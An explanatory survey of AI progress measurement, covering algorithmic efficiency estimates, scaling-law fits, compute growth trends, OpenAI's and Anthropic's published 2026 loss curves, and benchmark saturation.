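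Efficiency grows more slowly when measured at a fixed compute budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from the first version of the study, in which efficiency at the largest scale rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from one change, the switch to transformers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* removes both scale-dependent changes, which leaves a 2.6-fold gain, or about 9% a year.

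Progress might not have been this slow if compute had stayed flat. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected to do large runs. With a fixed compute budget, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories do.

### How well the reconstruction holds up

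The largest weakness is how far the results are extrapolated. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs at most 20.5 million. Ho (2026), lead author of the 22,000-fold estimate, points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Small errors in the exponents therefore change the total a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent changes made up most of the total across that range.

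The LSTM baseline is also open to question. It had a single layer. A two-layer version did worse at every size tested, but that doesn't show that one layer would be best in a model thousands of times larger. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, but concede that more extensive tuning might improve how LSTMs scale. If an LSTM's settings get further from the best ones as it grows, its curve will be too flat, and the transformer's growing advantage will be partly a result of poor tuning. The transformer's exponent is easier to trust because an independent study found values of 0.092 to 0.106, whereas very little has been published on how LSTMs scale.

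Limiting all models to 128 tokens at a time would have made the transformer's advantage look too small, because part of the transformer's better scaling comes from its use of long passages. A 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper scaling curve for transformers than for LSTMs, but a 2022 study of translation found little difference between pure transformers and models that combined transformer and LSTM parts. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute is fairly good, but the size of that advantage at the frontier is still uncertain.

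The table divides changes too cleanly into scale-dependent and scale-independent. The exponents of the 2017-style and modern transformers differ only slightly, 0.089 against 0.093, but that difference would make the modern parts worth nearly twice as much at 10²² FLOP as at 10¹⁶. Mixtures of experts may be a bigger exception. Their gain over ordinary transformers grows with compute in two studies that Forethought cites, but the estimates differ, with 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. The 88% share could therefore be too low.

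### Better data, and newer estimates of progress

The reconstruction leaves out most of the effect of better training data, since losses on different datasets aren't comparable. Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data was the main source of improvement, and that developers in 2022–24 had otherwise mostly scaled up models. Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one openly published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

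Here too, the gains didn't multiply. Multiplying the two would give a 44-fold gain, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They describe the effects of data and recipe as largely independent because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but effects can add in benchmark scores without the corresponding compute gains multiplying.

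The gains from better data may also shrink with scale. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, while large ones can absorb more of it, and aggressive filtering can leave too little text for a long training run. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small compute budgets but hurt at large enough ones. If the gains do shrink, the 12-fold figure would overstate the value of better data for the largest models.

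*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) looked at released models instead of running experiments. Over its sample period, improvements shared by all developers raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold, while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. This is a problem for older estimates that treated all developers as equally efficient at any given date. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, a statistical model can easily attribute the effect of compute to methods, or the reverse. Ho accepts that such biases could have made earlier estimates of the growth rate as much as nine times too high, or else too low.

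| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023, all scales together | About 2.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, at the compute frontier | About 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Data and recipes, 2019–2025, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57× |
| Byrnes | Learning algorithms since 2018, beyond the transformer and Chinchilla | About 1.3× |
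| Ho (2026) | All training, including reinforcement learning | About 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) |

These figures don't measure the same thing, which explains much of the spread. The highest is a personal best guess. Ho objects that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so 10× a year would make it about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although the two models' designs aren't very different. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent methods both help explain this gap, but isn't sure they explain all of it. Scale-dependence also can't explain why models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little.

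Byrnes checked the low estimate against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat cost about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2. That 600-fold saving could be the product of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from more efficient code and 8× from better data. Byrnes chose these numbers to fit the total, so this is evidence only that the low estimate is possible.

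Few of the estimates based on released models allow for an effect of scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that efficiency might improve faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but has too little data to check and assumes that it doesn't. Anyone who uses such an estimate to forecast progress under slower compute growth relies on that assumption.

### Would the test have picked out the transformer?

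The experiment would have been practical at the time. Each full set of runs took Gundlach and colleagues about 12 hours on eight Nvidia V100 chips, which came out in 2017. The transformer with parts from around 2017 already had a clearly better exponent than the LSTM. By the formula above, its gain roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in its compute, so a 100- to 1,000-fold range of compute would have been enough to see the pattern.

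In 2017, fewer people would have thought to check whether architecture changed the exponent. Researchers had begun to fit power laws to neural networks, and one well-known study that year found the same exponent for LSTMs and another recurrent design, and for two different optimizers. The common view was that the data determined the exponent and architecture changed only the constant. The later experiment also benefited from hindsight about learning rates and how much text to use.

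A scaling test was also barely necessary to show that the transformer was better. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, reported that its smaller model scored 27.3 on a standard test of English-to-German translation after 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of training. Google's LSTM-based system had scored 24.6 with an estimated seven times as much compute. The fitted curves for language modelling cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, so the transformer would have been ahead in almost any experiment worth running. A scaling test in 2018 could still have added a reason to expect the lead to keep growing.

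A method with a crossing point at higher compute would be much harder to spot. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some valuable methods may look modest, or even harmful, until researchers can do large runs. Forethought adds that growing compute eventually makes such methods easier to find. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it.

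We can't judge how reliable the test is from one success chosen in hindsight, and false alarms seem possible. "KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks" claimed a steeper scaling exponent in 2024 for networks that learn a function for each connection, but these networks haven't replaced the standard layers in language models.

### What the test says about current rivals

Hybrids of attention and recurrent layers have the strongest large-scale evidence, and their advantage looks mostly constant as compute grows. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of a transformer's attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a close relative of the state-space layers in Mamba. Their 7-billion-parameter model needed 35% fewer tokens to reach the same loss as a closely matched transformer, a gain in token efficiency of about 1.5×.

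Merrill and colleagues also trained both designs at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with five amounts of data each. They found no statistically clear difference in the exponents. When they fixed the exponents at a common value, the hybrid had a lower coefficient on data (83.7 against 94.9), so it needs fewer tokens by a fixed factor. They project that the token saving grows from 1.3× at 1 billion parameters to 1.9× at 70 billion, but this projection comes from a fit that lets the exponents differ. The uncertainty is large enough that the 95% interval for the difference in loss at 10²² FLOP includes zero.

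There is better evidence that model growth's advantage widens with compute. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) start training with a shallower network and, partway through, copy its middle layers to make it deeper. This needed 1.30 times less compute than a standard transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.55 times less at 10²⁰. They then trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times more compute than any run used to fit their scaling curves, and its loss was slightly better than predicted. They estimate a gain of 1.8× at that size and project 2.7× at 10²⁵ FLOP. Both figures compare the two designs' fitted curves rather than trained models.

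Even if the projection holds, this effect is much weaker than the transformer's. Each tenfold increase in the old method's compute raised the gain from model growth by about 9%. For the transformer over the LSTM, the fitted exponents imply an increase of about 90%. A method whose advantage grows by only 9% could become a standard addition to the transformer, but it would take a very long time to make the older design look obsolete.

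Chen and colleagues also show how easily tuning can decide the result. The gain from a smaller change, which rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back an early block's output, grew from 1.12× to 1.25× over the same range. But the improvement in the exponent disappeared when they reused the standard transformer's settings instead of tuning the new design separately. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), a study of models that pass text through the same layers several times, adds that the data often leave fitted exponents uncertain. It recommends comparing the lowest loss each design reaches with a given amount of compute.

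Text diffusion would fail the test on current evidence, though by less than researchers thought. The first scaling study found that diffusion needed 16 times as much compute as a standard language model to reach the same likelihood. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a substantially smaller gap. It also cites work in which diffusion models eventually overtook standard ones when both trained repeatedly on a limited supply of text. A test that gives every model fresh data would not show this, and developers may run short of fresh text before they run short of compute.

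## Measurements of compute and loss over time

Scaling experiments measure how loss changes with compute, so predicting next year's loss also requires knowing how fast compute will grow. People often call both the scaling law and the growth in spending on compute "scaling", although either can break down while the other continues.

### A formula for loss

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind fitted the formula that much later work uses:

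*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens of training text, and *E* the irreducible loss. The second and third terms are penalties for limited model size and limited data. *A* and *B* set how large the penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They came from more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and today's leading models are far outside that range.

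DeepMind had two larger models that took about the same compute to train, and the formula gives these losses for them:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Gopher was too large for the amount of text it trained on. Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters, did better on benchmarks, including MMLU (about 67%, compared with Gopher's 60%).

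Getting from this formula to loss as a function of compute takes three steps:

1. Training takes about *C* = 6*ND* operations, so with a fixed budget a larger model means less text.
2. The best split is the one where shifting compute between size and data no longer helps, which happens when α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β.
3. Solving for the loss at that split gives a reducible loss, *L* − *E*, that falls as *C*^(−αβ/(α + β)), or about *C*^(−0.154).

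With that exponent, halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times as much compute. The exponent depends on the estimate of *E*, because subtracting a larger constant makes the remaining loss seem to fall faster. This makes exponents from different studies hard to compare.

### How each regularity can fail alone

If training compute grows 5-fold a year, a 91-fold increase takes 2.8 years. If growth slows to 2-fold a year, the same increase takes 6.5 years. A chart of loss against date would then bend sharply, even if every new model fell exactly on the old curve of loss against compute. Someone reading the chart might wrongly conclude that scaling had stopped working.

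The reverse can happen if spending stays on trend but developers run out of text. Suppose they can find only 15 trillion tokens. In the formula, the data penalty then stays at 0.08 however large the model becomes, so extra compute reduces the loss by less and less, and the curve of loss against compute flattens. The curve could also flatten for reasons the formula doesn't include, such as a change in the exponents outside the range of the original experiments.

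Loss can also fall at fixed compute, because new methods and better data lower the whole curve of loss against compute. Each scaling law therefore holds for only one training recipe.

Extrapolation from small training runs to much larger ones has worked when the training recipe stayed the same. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Meta chose the size of its largest Llama 3 model, 405 billion parameters, by extending curves fitted at up to 10²² FLOP to a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developers reported these successes themselves, and companies have less reason to publish predictions that missed.

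### The correction of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, popularized the idea that loss follows a power law in model size, data and compute. Their trends covered models from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding table. Their main fits did not include a term for irreducible loss, but the power laws have held up well.

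The advice in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) on how to spend a larger compute budget did not last. The paper concluded that the best model size grows as *C*^0.73, where *C* is compute, and the amount of training text only as *C*^0.27. Given 1,000 times more compute, a developer following this rule would train a model 155 times larger on 6.5 times more text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents close to one half for both, so size and text should each grow about 32-fold. By then, several developers had built very large models on little text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their finding.

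Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the 2020 experiments' learning-rate schedule, which did not match the length of each run. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the old result and then removed the error step by step. They traced it to three causes: the 2020 work left out the compute used by the final layer, used a warm-up period too long for small models, and did not tune the optimizer settings for each model size. The learning-rate schedule turned out not to be essential to explaining the error. All three causes distorted the results for small models most, which tilted the curves and made the advice increasingly wrong as budgets grew.

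Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, found errors in this correction too. They recovered the data from one of Hoffmann and colleagues' charts and found that the published formula fitted the data poorly. The stated uncertainty was also implausibly small, since achieving it would have required more than 600,000 training runs. Their new fit gave α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which agrees better with the equal split that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Developers have since moved away from that split because a small model is cheaper to run, so it can be worth training it on far more text than the formula recommends. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

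### Why power laws appear

Researchers have several explanations for the power laws, most of which attribute them to the data. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the fact that the number of independent ways in which real data vary, *d*, is far smaller than their raw size suggests. A network with *N* parameters can divide the space of possible inputs into roughly *N* patches, each about *N*^(−1/*d*) wide. If the network makes a linear approximation within each patch, its error grows with the square of the width and its loss with the square of the error, so the loss falls as *N*^(−4/*d*). An exponent of 0.34 would imply that text varies in about 12 independent ways, while the 0.076 reported in 2020 would imply about 53. The gap between these estimates is a reason not to put much trust in either.

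*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), treats knowledge as a long list of separate skills and facts. A few are needed constantly and most rarely. The *k*th most common is needed with a frequency proportional to *k*^(−(1 + *a*)). If a model learns the most common ones first, the loss from the rest falls as a power of the number learned, with exponent *a*. The total loss falls smoothly even if the model learns each skill abruptly, because it sums over thousands of them.

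This second theory predicts that α = *a* and β = *a*/(1 + *a*) if each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters and needs a minimum number of examples. The original Chinchilla value of α implies a β of 0.25, fairly close to the fitted 0.28. The replication's α implies 0.26, but its fitted β was 0.37. The prediction roughly holds for one fit and fails for the other, though both use the same experiments, so the evidence can't yet settle whether the theory is right.

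*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) derives the power law from statistical patterns in the data, whose strengths also follow a power law, and predicts that performance levels off once a model has captured all of them. Nobody knows how far away that point is for models trained on human text. If the cause lies in the data, a scaling law should be more likely to hold when chips change than when training data changes. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws*, found support for this in image recognition, where keeping only the most informative examples made error fall faster than a power law.

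### How fast compute has grown

In 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold by the time of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, in late 2017. At the same rate, the largest run of mid-2025 would have taken more than 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, which came out that July and was among the largest runs up to then, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the extrapolation would have been too high by a factor of more than 10,000.

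Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 systems for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* and found much slower growth.

| Estimate | Systems covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2018) | Largest runs, 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues (2022) | Notable systems before 2010 | About 20 months | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues (2022) | Notable systems from 2010 | About 6 months | 4× |
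| Sevilla and colleagues (2022) | Very large systems from late 2015 | About 10 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI (2024) | Notable and frontier models, 2010–2024 | 5 to 6 months | 4–5× |
| Epoch AI (latest) | Leading language models | 5.2 months | 5× |

OpenAI's estimate was weak because it relied on a short series of record-holding systems. The series covered less than six years, and its last point, AlphaGo Zero, was so exceptional even among large systems that Sevilla and colleagues excluded it as an outlier. Training compute did keep growing exponentially after 2018, but the estimated rate was badly wrong, and the error in any forecast based on it would grow over time.

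The later estimates are steadier, but as the 10-month figure shows, they still depended heavily on which systems were grouped together. If forecasters had taken that figure as the frontier trend in 2022, they would have expected growth at about half the annual rate that Epoch AI later measured.

### What limits the growth

Spending on training can't keep rising at the same pace for long. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. At that rate, the cost would reach a trillion dollars around 2035.

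Epoch AI examined the physical limits in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), and estimated the largest run that each would allow by the end of the decade:

| Limit | Largest possible run in 2030 (central estimate) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Delays as chips exchange data | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Power is the tightest limit, but even that would allow a training run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. These estimates have wide ranges, and it is unclear whether anyone would pay for such a run. Compute growth could slow sooner if training runs stop getting longer around 2027, as Epoch AI expects. It would then fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers add chips faster.

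The data estimate includes images, video and text written by models; human text alone is scarcer. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public text at around 300 trillion tokens and projected that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can stretch it by training on the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, but the benefit of further passes faded.

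New information from Anthropic complicates the compute trend. Sam McCandlish, now the company's chief architect, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and often much less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that these included models that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and growth of 5-fold a year from there would have reached nearly 8 × 10²⁷ by November 2026. Most of that year's Claude models took at most a seventieth of that amount, though starting from GPT-4, which was large for its date, exaggerates the gap.

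McCandlish added that outsiders usually overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. Closed companies seldom publish these figures, so records of training compute over time rely on outside estimates, and some recent ones may be too high. Kaplan, who like McCandlish later co-founded Anthropic, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. Compute would still matter a great deal in that case, because developers need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. But the size of the largest single run, which has the longest record, would be a weaker indicator of how capable the models are.

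### The claim that pretraining was ending

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had championed scaling, thought the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. At the NeurIPS conference a month later, Sutskever said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. This was mainly a claim about the supply of text and was compatible with the scaling laws, though many people took it to mean that the laws had failed.

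OpenAI's own record came out two years later. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of the company's base models (models after pretraining but before reinforcement learning) on held-out code from its own codebase. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, and 机器之心 give these values:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 0.91 |
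| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

A loss of 0.91 corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of 40%, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. People who thought in late 2024 that pretraining had stalled were therefore describing OpenAI's models fairly accurately, but they were wrong to expect the stall to last. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, had already reached a lower loss in early 2025, and the loss fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards.

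### Measuring the break

Cotra, Denain and their co-author fitted two lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model, and found that loss fell 7.1 times as fast after February 2026 as before (0.156 a year against 0.022). METR has since widened this to a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written, human-reviewed article on a Swedish news site.

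Neither line describes the loss well. Before 2026 the loss dropped sharply once, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then stayed roughly flat for a long time, except for GPT-4.5, which was lower. Part of the later fall only brought OpenAI's models back to GPT-4.5's level. Counting only record lows, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.066 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is still a clear speed-up, but less than fourfold.

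The faster line also can't continue for long. It would take the loss from 0.761 to zero in under five years, and no model can predict code perfectly. Aubard notes that the lowest possible loss on this test is unknown. Pachocki discusses an extrapolated range of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what a model at that level could do.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan responded by publishing the equivalent curve for Anthropic. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and in different units. The shapes of the two curves can therefore be compared, but not their values. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, three successive Sonnet models stayed at 0.279 from mid-2024 to early 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 0.237 in November 2026.

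机器之心 describes the curve as steepening markedly in 2026, but it dates Fable 5.2 to September, which makes the recent fall look faster than it was. Anthropic announced the model on 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. With that date, whether the curve steepened depends on which models one includes:

| Models compared | Change in loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 (March 2023) to Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.313 to 0.250 | 0.020 |
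| Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 0.250 to 0.237 | 0.022 |
| Unreleased models, August to November 2026 | 0.238 to 0.225 | 0.052 |

The rate of improvement hardly increased through Fable 5.2. The unreleased models improved about two and a half times as fast as the long-run rate, but there are only three of them, spread over three months. Combining them with the released models would also exaggerate the slope, because a company has a model internally before the public does. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss probably did fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that the contrast is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

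### Explanations for OpenAI's speed-up

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while it kept developing better methods and acquiring chips. Once it solved the problem, it could use all of these improvements at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. That date is close to the break in METR's fit. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would also be enough time for another large run, which outsiders estimate takes three or four months. gw considers this the default hypothesis but doesn't claim that it is certain.

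A rough calculation with the scaling law supports the idea. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.5 and the exponent of 0.154 applies, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.761 would take 19 times as much compute, counting better methods as extra compute. Growth of 5-fold a year over the same 44 months would have supplied about 370 times as much, before any improvement in methods. On these assumptions, OpenAI's pretraining was still behind the industry's compute trend in November 2026, even after its fastest year. But the required increase rises from 19-fold to about 250-fold if the lowest possible loss is 0.65, or to about 130-fold if the exponent is 0.093, like that of the small transformers in the LSTM comparison. Changing both assumptions would reverse the conclusion.

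AI systems may also have begun to speed up the research itself, which would be more consequential. Writing ten days before OpenAI released its figures, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took an earlier METR report as evidence that AI labour had roughly doubled the speed of AI research without running into a shortage of compute. A doubling could not by itself make loss fall seven times as fast, and it should also have shown up at other companies whose researchers rely on AI. Anthropic's released models show little sign of it, though its unreleased models are consistent with an effect of about that size. Both explanations could hold. Most likely, catching up produced the abrupt break at OpenAI, and AI assistance added an effect that can't be isolated from the loss curves.

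Flaws in the measurement could also have shaped the curve. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. A small test set is a poor explanation for a fall that continued over several models, because all were tested on the same code and random error would raise some results and lower others. Bias is a more serious worry, and Ord has also argued that newer models train on more code, so a test on code would overstate their general improvement. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured 19 open models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the choice of text made little difference. That counts against Ord's objection, although OpenAI's training mix may have changed more than those of the open models.

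The effect of changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is easier to assess because its direction is known. GPT-4o has a larger vocabulary than GPT-4, and larger vocabularies tend to produce longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If tokens became 5% longer, a model with GPT-4's skill would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's score of 0.904 would then understate its improvement over GPT-4, and the trend before 2026 would look flatter than it was. Correcting for this would reduce METR's ratio from seven to around four. The tokenizer change would not explain the fall in 2026, which came long after the switch.

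The most useful missing fact is each model's training compute, which Raschka asked to see on the horizontal axis of the same chart. If the 2026 models fall on the curve through GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, the scaling law held throughout and only OpenAI's spending on pretraining changed. If they fall well below it, methods or data improved. The coming year's losses will also help distinguish a catch-up, which should fade once the backlog of ideas and chips is used up, from a speed-up due to AI research assistance, which should persist or grow.

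Policy may spoil that test. Pachocki published the figures to propose common limits on loss, which developers would not cross until they could monitor their models better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. A slower fall in loss in 2027 could therefore result from a decision instead of a technical limit. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also warns that a limit would give developers a reason to make their loss look worse, for example by changing how they lower the learning rate at the end of training. They would lose almost nothing by doing so, since no customer pays for a low loss. The series might then become unreliable once limits were based on it.

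### Why capability indices show no matching break

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, which both combine many benchmarks, did not also speed up in early 2026, as they should have if loss measured everything that matters in a model. Part of the reason is that base-model loss leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, against 149 for o3. Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

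In Ivanov's sample of 19 open models released between January 2025 and July 2026, a simple formula using only loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points for each later year of release, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) therefore came without any fall in loss. The share at closed companies could be quite different.

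This explains how scores can rise while loss stays flat, as happened at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. It doesn't explain why scores didn't rise faster when loss began to fall quickly. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested an answer in a note on 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Both indices let models write at length, so getting better at using the extra tokens can raise scores even when the base model has barely changed. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly in that way before 2026 and mostly through pretraining since.

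For the indices to show no break, the first kind of progress must have slowed at about the time the second sped up. That is a convenient coincidence, though a company could produce it by moving researchers and chips from one to the other. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a less thoroughly reviewed format than its usual reports. OpenAI has found that its models complete more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, which gives the idea some indirect support. A direct test would limit the same models to a few output tokens and score them. If Kinniment and colleagues are right, those scores should show a break in early 2026.

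## Benchmark scores and capability indices

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but most claims about AI progress are about what models can do, and the usual evidence for them is benchmark scores. Any one benchmark eventually saturates as models approach the maximum score, so researchers who want a longer record combine many benchmarks into an index or measure ability in a unit without a ceiling, such as the time humans need to do the same tasks.

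### Why scores on a single test follow an S-curve

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives the probability *p* that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

*p* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If the ability of AI models rises by the same amount every year, their score still follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which rises slowly at first, fastest at 50%, and slowly near 100%. The gain in ability that takes one model from 50% to 73% would take a better model only from 95% to 98%.

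A benchmark averages over questions of different difficulty, which stretches the score curve but leaves both ends flat. Mistakes in the answer key can also put the real ceiling below 100%. A saturated score is therefore no evidence that progress in general has slowed. At the bottom of the curve, models can improve for years while scoring close to zero, which makes the later climb look like a sudden leap. A stall in the middle of the range, with plenty of solvable questions left, would be better evidence that progress on that skill had slowed.

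### How quickly benchmarks saturate

*Mapping Global Dynamics of Benchmark Creation and Saturation in Artificial Intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Many quickly came close to saturation, and many others were never widely used. The neglected ones make it hard to state a typical lifetime, since a benchmark that nobody tries to beat can stay unsaturated forever.

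The lifetimes of famous benchmarks have become shorter. In 2020, Facebook's researchers launched Dynabench, a platform for tests that change as models improve. They noted that programs had taken about 18 years to match people on MNIST, six on ImageNet and one on GLUE, a set of language tasks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks that developers of language models cite in their technical reports. Nearly half were saturated, older ones more often. Keeping the test questions secret did not seem to delay saturation.

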